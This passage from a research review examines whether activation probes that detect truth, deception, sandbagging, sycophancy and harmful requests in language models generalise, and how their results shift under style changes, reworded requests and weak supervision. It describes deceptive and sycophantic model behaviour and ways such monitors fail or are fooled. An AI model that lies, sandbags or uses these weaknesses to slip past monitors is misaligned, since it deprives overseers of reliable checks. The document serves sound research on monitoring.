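On short answers, the probe beat the model's own answer probability only when it had been trained on the same dataset. The probe in the table is a multilayer perceptron, but a linear probe trained by gradient descent degraded similarly in a smaller comparison. The linear probe's ratio was 0.52 when trained on the same dataset (0.58 for the perceptron), 0.24 when the test dataset was left out of training (0.29), and 0.26 when trained on a different task (0.25).

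The choice of layer can matter much more on unfamiliar data than on the data a probe was trained on. With short answers, moving the probe from the middle layer to the last lowered its ratio from 0.63 to 0.54 on its own dataset. When the probe was trained on several datasets from a different task, the same move lowered the ratio from 0.35 to −0.14. However, most of these results come from one training run, and individual values can be unstable. On one dataset, a last-layer probe's result was −0.33 in a single run but −0.02 when Stacey and colleagues averaged five runs.

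A probe can transfer poorly even when the new activations still contain information about correctness. Stacey and colleagues plotted activations along the directions that best predicted correctness in the training data. Correct and incorrect answers were partly separate on familiar data, but the separation largely disappeared when the training data came from a different task. Linear probes trained on each dataset separately still did well, so the information was still there, but the relation between the activations and correctness had changed.

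A changed relation might mean that the model represents correctness differently for each task, or that the probe learned something else that correlated with correctness in training. The second could happen with one of the datasets, a set of biomedical questions, because the model sometimes answered just "yes" or "no" and these answers received low correctness scores. A probe could have predicted part of the label by detecting whether the answer came with an explanation, though this alone was not enough for good performance.

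The results for long answers also depend heavily on how correctness is judged. The table uses AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. When another language model supplied the labels for both training and testing on the biomedical questions, the ratio was 0.69 on the same dataset, 0.31 with that dataset left out and 0.46 after training on a different task. When scored with AlignScore, the same probes had a ratio of −0.08 on the dataset they had trained on. The two measures clearly label long answers differently, so some of the apparent failure to transfer comes from the labels.

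### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

By 2026 there was evidence of both good and bad transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) allows for both by proposing that some directions in the activations track truth in many domains, some track it in only one, and others fall in between. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of these directions.

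They assembled five kinds of statement: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes"), logical ("99 < 100"), fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical, which judge whether a described action is wrong. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each kind except the ethical ones, which came from an existing dataset. The false statements were made in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong name, so that no single wording would reveal which statements were false.

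In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, logistic regression probes on layer 33 had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and transferred well to the other four kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitional truths reached 0.99 on empirical ones. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe design by their transfer among these same datasets, which somewhat inflates the results. More seriously, they asked Gemini for basic, widely known and uncontroversial facts, so the empirical statements, and probably the other kinds, can't separate truth from common belief any better than Marks and Tegmark's could.

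Two further datasets concern lying. For the sycophantic one, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked the questions again, adding a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch from the model's original answer to the expert's as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest response to the same question and biography, where the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model gave it.

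For the other dataset, expectation-inverted, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Here a false statement counts as honest because it does what the user asked, and a true statement counts as a lie.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on both datasets, close to chance. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. But probes trained on all domains together did well on each domain, about as well as the best individual probes.

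The labels in the expectation-inverted dataset are reversed, so a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and the score of 0.55 corresponds to 0.45 for literal truth. Under the instruction to pretend, the probes therefore tracked neither what was true nor what the user expected. The 0.28 came from a probe that had learned to give false statements high scores. It still did so to some extent with ordinary statements, where its AUROC as a falsehood detector was about 0.72, so part of what it had learned transferred with the sign reversed.

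The joint probe must score true statements higher in ordinary cases and false ones higher when the user has asked for dishonesty, so it can't be tracking literal truth in both. Something like whether a statement suits the situation fits the labels better, as does a combination of different rules for each domain.

The sycophancy labels are also ambiguous. A model that defers to a professor on a physics question may have revised its answer rather than lied, and the model switched more often when it was less confident. Ying and colleagues tried keeping only confident answers and, separately, only cases where the original answer was correct, and got similar results. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out deference to an expert. The expert also disagrees with the model's original answer in every lie and agrees with it in every honest case, so a probe could score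 perfectly on this dataset by detecting disagreement. The dataset has no cases where the expert disagrees and the model keeps its answer, which would help distinguish a probe for lying from a probe for disagreement.

### Comparing the directions of two probes

One way to check whether two probes have found the same thing is to compute the cosine similarity of their weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Ying and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading because it counts every direction equally, while the activations vary mainly along a few. Their data vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. Earlier researchers had taken near-zero similarities between truth probes as evidence that models have several distinct notions of truth.

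They use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries, with variances 100 and 1, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposite. The weighted version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. It is higher because the probes give opposite weights only to the second entry, which varies too little to have much effect on their scores.

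Across pairs of domains, a straight line fitted to the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This undermines the argument from right angles, because probes that look unrelated by cosine similarity may classify the same data in nearly the same way.

The result explains less about transfer than one might assume from the number. The expression w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the whole formula is the correlation between those scores. If probe B was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, its scores are close to the correct labels. A probe whose scores correlate with B's will also correlate with the labels, and its AUROC will be high. Much of the fit probably comes from this identity, though Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical account to future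 work. The measure also can't replace labels, because finding w_B requires labelled examples from the target domain.

Ying and colleagues also compared base models with the chat models that developers made from them by further training. In the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying, which is already too low for a reliable detector. In the chat versions, it fell to 0.62 and 0.59. The Qwen models they tested showed a similar change only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the further training moves sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods in the activations, and that this may help to explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other.

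### Removing directions one at a time

Failure to transfer doesn't show what else the activations contain. To find out, Ying and colleagues removed directions and then tested what was left. Their main procedure adapts an older method called iterative nullspace projection. They first train a probe on all domains together and delete its direction w from every activation h:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)·w

They then train a new probe on the remaining activations, delete its direction too, and repeat. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. The first probe was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the next few also did well across domains.

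After removing five of these general directions, Ying and colleagues removed others shared by smaller groups of domains (the paper's text and appendix differ on how many). They then trained a separate probe on each domain. Most of these probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others. The activations therefore contained domain-specific information about the labels that ordinary training on a single domain had not isolated. It is less certain that all of this information concerns truth. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that text written by a model may contain spurious patterns, and a pattern peculiar to one dataset would also look like a domain-specific truth direction.

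In a second experiment, they used LEACE, a method that removes whatever a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen label, to erase the information about one kind of truth. They then retrained probes on the other kinds. Performance on the erased kind fell to chance, while the other probes still worked perfectly in their own domains. But these probes now transferred well to some domains and failed on others, and which ones depended on what had been erased. This would be expected if domains share some directions with certain other domains but not all.

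### What failed transfer and joint training can show

If a probe trained on one domain fails on another, a direction that works for both may still exist. Probes trained on other kinds of truth were close to chance on sycophancy, but the joint probe worked on both sycophancy and those other kinds. Poor transfer alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has no general representation of truth.

A joint probe's success also does not establish that the domains share a truth feature. A model might store truth about cities in one entry of its activation vector and truth about numbers in another. A city statement would then have the activation (t, 0) and a number statement (0, t), where t is +1 for true and −1 for false. A probe trained on cities would learn the direction (1, 0) and score every number statement zero. A joint probe, trained on both domains, would learn (1, 1) and classify both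 perfectly, although they share no feature in the model. If a third domain used a third entry, the joint probe would be at chance on it.

Real activations could contain several such entries for each domain. Joint training could then find several "general" directions in succession, each a different combination of specific ones, so the removal procedure doesn't rule this out either. This can't fully explain the results for the five kinds of truth, because probes trained on one kind did well on the others without seeing them. It could still plausibly explain how the joint probe handles the sycophantic and expectation-inverted data.

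Ying and colleagues consider the same explanation in light of an experiment in which they added truth directions to Llama-8B's activations while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones by 0.05 on average, measured as a difference in log probability. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and a factual test may favour directions learned from factual statements. Still, the general direction may have been useful for classification without the model using it.

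Even probes trained on the same data can differ in this way while having similar classification accuracy. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of LLaMA-2-13B along each probe's direction to make the model treat false translations as true. They scored the effect from 0, for no effect, to 1, for treating the false statements like true ones. The difference of averages from the city statements scored 0.77 and logistic regression on the same statements scored 0.13, although the two probes classified translations about equally well.

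Leaving a whole domain out of joint training would test generality more fairly than including every domain. In the results for answer correctness, the ratio for long answers fell from 0.32 to 0.03 when the test dataset was left out. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as diverse as possible, but warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new types of deception. This risk already appears in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), where activation-based lie detectors did much worse on models trained to hide their beliefs than on models only prompted to lie.

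## Transfer to deception, harmful requests and other behaviour

A truth probe scores statements, but a developer monitoring a model usually wants to know whether the model is lying to its user or hiding what it can do, or whether the user is asking for help with something harmful. Natural examples of a model deceiving someone are scarce and hard to label, so most researchers produce them by telling the model to deceive. The instruction then coincides with deception in the training data, and a probe may detect the instruction without detecting any deceit.

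### Instructed honesty and dishonesty

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report the strongest positive result. They told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, inserted a simple true fact as its response, and trained a logistic regression probe on the activations to classify which instruction the model had received. They then applied the probe to responses the model wrote itself in more realistic scenarios, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.

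This is a large transfer for a probe, because its training data contain no deception, only true facts that the model did not write. The same kinds of fact follow both instructions, so the probe can't have learned to detect false statements or particular topics. But the training data don't separate deceiving from being instructed to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probe depends partly on whether the scenario relates to deception, not only on whether the response is deceptive. It sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and follow-up work found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

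How much the ambiguity matters depends on how often the two labels differ, and Jayabahu gives a formula for this. Suppose a model faces the same situations equally often under an honest and a deceptive instruction, and lies at rates d₁ and d₂ respectively. Then "told to lie" and "lied" agree in this fraction of cases:

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases under one honest instruction and 68.8% under the matching deceptive one, so labels based on the instruction agreed with labels based on whether the model lied 78.5% of the time. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, which made the two sets of labels identical. If the labels agree in 95% of cases, a researcher needs about 500 trials to expect 25 examples where they disagree. A researcher can calculate the agreement rate from the two lying rates alone, without a probe or activations, but none of the four closest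 studies that Jayabahu examined reports both rates.

Jayabahu also trained probes to identify the type of instruction in his ally and rival game, then tested them only on rival trials with the deceptive instruction. The model sometimes disobeyed and told the truth, so lying varied while the type of instruction did not. He held out one wording of the instruction at a time, and two of the five wordings produced enough obedient and disobedient trials for a test. The probes' final-layer AUROCs for lying were 0.607 and 0.080 on those two wordings. These results show that a probe can learn the instruction without ranking lies above truthful answers, but two results can't establish how often such probes fail. Jayabahu also used none of the models or datasets of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

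### Changes of style

Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested a different competing label, the style of the response. Four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. Probes on the last token of the response had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on held-out questions.

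Kumar then added a second instruction to both prompts, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", and applied the same probes without retraining. Honest and deceptive responses now shared a style, so a probe that tracked deception should have been largely unaffected. Averaged over eight styles, the AUROC fell to 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485 in the four models, ordered from smallest to largest. Kumar argues that the probes had learned differences in style between the plain honest and deceptive answers, and that larger models overwrite those differences because they follow the new style instruction more faithfully.

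The differences must be fairly subtle, because a classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of about 0.56 or less for every model. Kumar also ruled out the model's uncertainty about its next word as the main signal, because removing the part of the signal that this uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

To test whether the failure was permanent, Kumar retrained the probes for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models with examples in four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 in the smaller model and 0.983 in the larger. Compared with the earlier 0.485, this appears to be a large recovery from a modest change to the training data.

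Most of the recovery came from a change of layer, however. The probe that scored 0.485 was on layer 27, whereas the retrained probe was on layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain responses already scored 0.921 on the same four unseen styles, so the extra training data account only for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983. That is still a useful gain, especially for sarcastic responses, where the AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932. Probes on both layers were almost perfect on plain responses, so the layer 27 probe's failure on other styles could not have been predicted from those results.

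Kumar's style test can't distinguish deception from the instruction to deceive, because every deceptive prompt in it still contained the words "Deliberately give a false answer". Some of the plain data can, because 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive responses, depending on the model, contained the correct answer. The probe separated these responses from honest answers with AUROCs of 0.999 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.998 in the 27-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.998 and 1.000 for the successful lies. A probe for actual lying should have scored them like honest answers.

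Kumar sorted the responses with a crude text match, which counted "World War II" as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII". But a few such errors can't explain nearly perfect separation in both groups. Kumar concludes that the probes more likely detect the deceptive prompt than the deceptive response, but allows that they may detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out. The retrained probes could have learned a version of the same signal that persists when the style changes.

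### Different kinds of deception

If probes detect instructions, their performance should depend heavily on the instruction's wording. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 probes trained on Gemma-2-9B-IT by the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probes differed in the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens they read. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. The instruction pair mattered as much in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

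Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the model's statements. The design almost rules out content as the explanation. Each fact appears equally often with the honest and the deceptive instruction, so no property of the facts can predict the label. The researchers also excluded the last five tokens of each response from the probe's input, to keep it from detecting whether the completed statement was true. It is harder to show that the probes detect intention rather than the instruction, because the two have the same label in the training data.

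They next wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses. Several of these datasets came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. The table compares the original honest/deceptive pair with the best specialised pair for each dataset.

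| Test data | Original pair | Best specialised pair |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The single pair that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721 over the ten datasets. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception concern them and train a probe for each, rather than look for a universal detector.

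The right-hand column is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best pair after seeing the results. To check how much this mattered, they chose a probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences between pairs are partly real. The rankings were least stable for doubling down, which has one of the largest gains in the table.

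They also generated a test set for each kind of deception, to see whether someone could pick the right probe in advance. The matching probe beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 sets, but it was among the best three on only 8. On several sets, many probes scored highly whether or not they matched. The prompts used to generate these sets asked for the behaviour, so the test again cannot distinguish the behaviour from the request for it.

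In one MASK example, a prompt instructs the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully. The original probe flags the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about overt lying does not. This is a conflict example, because the situation calls for deception but the response is honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may classify a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

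Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 for deliberate underperformance and other behaviours in a model with 70 billion parameters. Using the same pair of instructions, Natarajan and colleagues got 0.518 for deliberate underperformance in a model with 9 billion. The smaller model may represent deception less clearly, or its responses may differ in ways that affect the probe. Natarajan and colleagues did not repeat the dataset comparison on the larger model, so the difference does not refute the original result, but it does show that the method can't be relied on in every model.

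### Training on one deceptive dataset and testing on another

The probes in the experiments above learn from an artificial contrast between two instructions. Kumar instead trained probes on deceptive behaviour itself, using three datasets: the questions answered falsely on instruction, role-play that calls for deception, and responses that contradict the model's own beliefs. The probes were almost perfect on the dataset they were trained on, but their performance on the other two varied widely. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on role-play reached AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.854 on the other datasets. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC on contradicted beliefs was 0.222 for the role-play probe and 0.147 for the probe trained on instructed falsehoods.

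Kumar tested whether these probes transferred poorly because they used the wrong layer for the new data. Retraining them at the layer that worked best for the target dataset did not help on average. The exact figures are uncertain because the six transfer scores for the largest model average 0.42 in one analysis and 0.60 in another that should give the same result. Both averages are far below the near-perfect scores within each dataset.

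A 2026 forum post reported similar trouble with data that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released. Its author fed the large model's responses to five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and trained separate probes on role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Average AUROCs within a dataset were between 0.88 and 0.91, but the average over 30 tests on a different dataset was 0.468.

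This post is the work of a single author. Unlike in the original experiment, the probes were not trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty, and the small models read another model's deception rather than deceiving anyone themselves. The author's check on one model also fell just short of a minimum score set in advance. The post therefore provides little evidence about whether the original probe works on the original model, but more about the effects of training a probe on a single deceptive dataset.

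Probes trained on role-play and tested on deliberate underperformance had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52. The role-play data are free-form dialogue and the underperformance data are multiple-choice answers, so the probe may have learned a feature of the format that goes with one label in the first dataset and the opposite label in the second. The author did not test this. Probes trained on the underperformance data scored 0.99 or more on held-out examples even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which also suggests that those data contain a shortcut.

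### Harmful requests

A probe trained to detect harmful requests could instead detect their vocabulary and phrasing, though not an instruction to deceive, since the task doesn't require the model to deceive anyone. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that separate harmful from ordinary requests using the activation at the last token. Their main classifier, a linear support vector machine, was more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the training datasets.

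They compared it with naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier that sees only which words or short sequences of words a text contains. Naive Bayes was 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% on most pairs of datasets. This shows that wording is enough to separate the two classes on data like the training data, which is all the comparison used. It doesn't show that the probe relies on wording. Probes on the model's first layer, before it has done much processing, were already 94–98% accurate, which also suggests that wording is enough.

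Accuracy fell sharply on other datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, trained to separate one set of forbidden questions from ordinary instructions, detected only 0.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. The same probe flagged 5.4% of the ordinary requests in another dataset, so a badly placed threshold alone does not explain the low detection rate. If the probe had still given harmful requests the higher scores, it would have flagged them more often than ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models with this pair of datasets, and at the thresholds used, six of the probes did worse than flagging requests at random, because they flagged ordinary requests more often than HarmBench's harmful ones.

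A possible reason is that the probes learned to separate questions from instructions. The harmful training examples were questions and the ordinary ones were mostly instructions, but many harmful requests in the test data were instructions. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of phrasing more generally, but not this explanation.

In one experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in requests with innocent ones while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of the new requests "ordinary", depending on the model and datasets. When GPT-4o paraphrased these innocent requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Phrasing therefore affected the probes' decisions even when the harmful content was gone. Odd wording may have contributed to the low accuracy, because GPT-4o was also told to choose replacements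 that sounded like the original words. Paraphrasing would have removed some of that oddness along with the original structure.

The probes also reacted to vocabulary. They raised false alarms on 40–80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". *The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect in probes for malicious intent, whose AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. If the probes could use only those words, removing them should have left the AUROC near 0.5. A value below 0.10 means that something in the remaining text still separated the classes well, but the probes usually scored harmless requests as more malicious than malicious ones.

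When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly, the models correctly classified between 96.5% and 100% of requests as harmful or ordinary. This rules out an inability to distinguish the two as the explanation, but it does not show that a linear probe could read the answer from the last token of a request when the model has not been asked for it. Training a ceiling probe on the new datasets would test that.

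Their altered requests are good conflict examples for testing whether a probe detects harmfulness or phrasing. Together with the alarming but harmless questions, they also help test whether it detects harmfulness or vocabulary. But each probe was trained on one harmful dataset and one ordinary dataset, so we can't tell from these experiments what a probe would learn if its ordinary examples included innocent requests with suspicious phrasing.

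### Evidence in the text and the format

A probe can also succeed by detecting a passage that reveals the behaviour, as the sandbagging probes in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* apparently did. The study covers sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias as well as sandbagging. Filtering out the revealing passages lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. On models trained to show bias without putting it into words, the AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

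Filtering exposes a probe's reliance on evidence that a person could have read in the text. For monitoring, a probe that needs such evidence offers little beyond an ordinary text classifier. Worse performance after filtering does not show that the probe followed a different property, because a sound probe will also do worse if the behaviour is harder to detect without a written admission. Not every result in this area is negative. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues found that sycophancy probes trained on one set of factual questions transferred well to others.

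A probe can also detect a prompt's format instead of the property it was trained to detect. Some researchers have used probes to argue that models recognise when they are being evaluated, but benchmarks tend to have a characteristic layout, which the probes might be detecting instead. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varies format separately from whether a prompt belongs to an evaluation, and reports that probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured benchmark format. Layout could therefore explain the earlier results, though models may still recognise evaluations in some way that these probes missed.

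### Narrow training data or no single thing to detect

The failures with deception have two main explanations. One is that the training data are too narrow, so probes learn a style, an instruction or a format that happens to match the label. That would be a reason to broaden the training data. The other is that "deception" covers several things that a model represents separately. In that case no amount of data would reveal a common direction, and a set of specialised probes would be a better choice.

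Kumar's results support the first explanation for style. Adding four styles to the training data improved performance on four others, at the same layer and with the same kind of deception. But a probe that works across styles may still fail when the model conceals something instead of stating a falsehood.

Kumar supports the second explanation with a geometric argument. A probe restricted to the direction in which the activations vary most had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and Kumar concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction. But the full probe also uses a single direction, the weight vector w, and it was almost perfect. The restricted probe's failure shows only that the direction of greatest variation is not the one that separates the classes. The poor transfer between datasets is better evidence for separate representations, although narrow training would also produce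 it.

Natarajan and colleagues' specialised probes, which matched the instructions to the kind of deception, raised the average AUROC by about 0.11. Ceiling probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The original probe fell short of them by roughly 0.30 on average, so matching closed only about a third of the gap. Some of the remaining gap could reflect shortcuts in the target datasets, which ceiling probes can use. The rest suggests that even a well-matched instruction is a poor substitute for examples of the behaviour.

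Scores well below 0.5 are more informative than scores near it. If two kinds of deception used unrelated directions and the datasets had nothing else in common, a probe trained on one would score at chance on the other. For the AUROC to be 0.147, or 0.157 to 0.273 in five models, the datasets must share something that predicts opposite labels in each, as a competing label does on conflict examples. These failures therefore look more like the result of narrow training than of unrelated kinds of deception, although neither study identifies the competing label.

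As with the different kinds of truth, it would be fairer to train a probe on all but one kind of deception, then compare its performance on the omitted kind with that of a ceiling probe. If performance improves steadily as the training data cover more kinds, narrow data were the main problem. If it stays low while the ceiling probe performs well, the case for separate representations is stronger.

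Such a comparison would also need honest responses to prompts that encourage deception and, if possible, deceptive responses to prompts that do not. Otherwise a probe could detect only the instruction to deceive and still transfer between kinds of deception, which would make it seem to have found what they have in common. Even a probe that passed would need retesting as the model changed. Jayabahu cites experiments which found that further reward training can degrade probes trained on other domains, even when nothing in the training targets those probes.

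## Tests with a weak supervisor or only easy examples

Most of the tests so far trained probes on correct labels from narrow data. Developers overseeing a model that knows more than they do will also have some wrong labels, and they can label only the easier questions reliably. Researchers have imitated both problems in experiments.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of a human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels for half of the data and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model, the student, only on the small model's labels. To estimate how well the student could have done with perfect supervision, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. They tested all three models on held-out questions.

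Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

A student trained on a weak supervisor's labels could learn to predict either the truth or the supervisor's answers. The supervisor's answers fit the labels perfectly, while the truth fits them only where the supervisor was right, so a student that fits the labels exactly will copy every mistake.

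The supervisor's mistakes are the conflict examples, but PGR measures performance on them only indirectly. In the example above, the supervisor gets 40 questions in 100 wrong. One student might correct 10 of these and give the supervisor's answer to every other question. Another might correct 25 but get 15 wrong that the supervisor got right. Both are 70% accurate and have a PGR of 0.5, although the first repeats 30 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes and the second repeats 15. PGR also becomes erratic when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. For example, PGR is 2 if the supervisor is at 79%, the ceiling at 80% and the student at 81%.

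### Results with fine-tuned students

The main experiments fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family. Unlike probing, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks converted into yes-or-no questions, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, though it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. The worst results were for reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer), where the PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This is discouraging because, of the three tasks, reward modelling is the one developers already use to train models on human judgements.

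Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tasks with a "confidence loss", which rewards the student for trusting its own answers. In place of the supervisor's label, the student learns from a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% probability of being true, the student favours "true", which is rounded to 1, and α is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training pushes the student further towards "true" even though the supervisor rated the statement as probably false. The cut-off for rounding shifts so that half of each batch counts as true. This keeps the student from giving every statement the same answer, but it assumes that the classes are balanced.

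With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It slightly hurt smaller students. The confidence loss amplifies the student's existing leanings, so it should help only where those are closer to the truth than the supervisor's labels.

Without the confidence loss, students often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its most accurate point would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels, which wouldn't be available in practice. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

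### Linear probes trained on weak labels

The most relevant results for probes are in an appendix. For the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, Burns and colleagues froze the model and trained only a new linear classifier on its activations. On a subset of the language tasks, accuracy changed with the sizes of supervisor and student in much the same way as under fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gave better results overall, but probes were much quicker to train, so the team used them to try out ideas, including the confidence loss, which first showed promise in these experiments.

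So linear probes can also be more accurate than the labels they were trained on, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they are especially prone to copying a supervisor. The comparison is loose, however, because Burns and colleagues plotted the probes' accuracies without stating PGR values, and methods with similar curves could still differ substantially in how many mistakes they copy.

AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled 40,000 photographs, and linear probes on two newer image models learned from its labels.

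| | Probe on ResNet-50 | Probe on ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (AlexNet) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Probe trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

The probe on ViT-B/8 is more accurate than the other student, so anyone choosing a monitor would prefer it. Its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher.

The image experiment also addresses the concern that GPT-4's knowledge may be unusually easy to elicit in the language tasks. Its training text contains a great deal of human writing about subjects such as science and ethics, probably including questions much like those in the tests. Knowledge that no human has written down might be harder to elicit. The two image networks had learned from pictures without labels, so they had never been shown the task, but their probes still recovered about half of the gap.

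A probe's PGR uses a probe trained on correct labels as its ceiling, so it doesn't measure how far probes fall short of fine-tuned models. On average over a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels were 72% accurate, while models fine-tuned on correct labels reached 82%. A weakly supervised probe could therefore have a PGR of 1 and still be ten points less accurate than a model fine-tuned on correct labels. Some of this gap may come from the choice of layer, since Burns and colleagues probed only the last one.

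They also fine-tuned a model on weak labels, then trained a probe on it with correct labels. This probe was 78% accurate, so fine-tuning on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier for a linear probe to read. This method cannot find the right answers without correct labels, because the probe is trained on them.

### When a probe corrects its supervisor

The two-feature example from earlier shows when a probe copies its supervisor. The activation is again h = (a·t + ε₁, b·c + ε₂), where t is the truth, but c is now the supervisor's answer and b is how salient that answer is in the student's activations. Suppose the supervisor is right about 80% of true statements and 80% of false ones, and we train the probe to predict c. Among statements the supervisor calls true, t averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the difference of averages points along (0.6a, b).

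The table gives the results for a = 2 with a threshold of zero. The ceiling uses the same method with correct labels.

| Salience of the supervisor's answer (b) | Probe's accuracy | Share of supervisor's mistakes corrected | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 95% | 81% | 98% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 85% | 25% | 95% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 80% | 2% | 86% | 0.07 |

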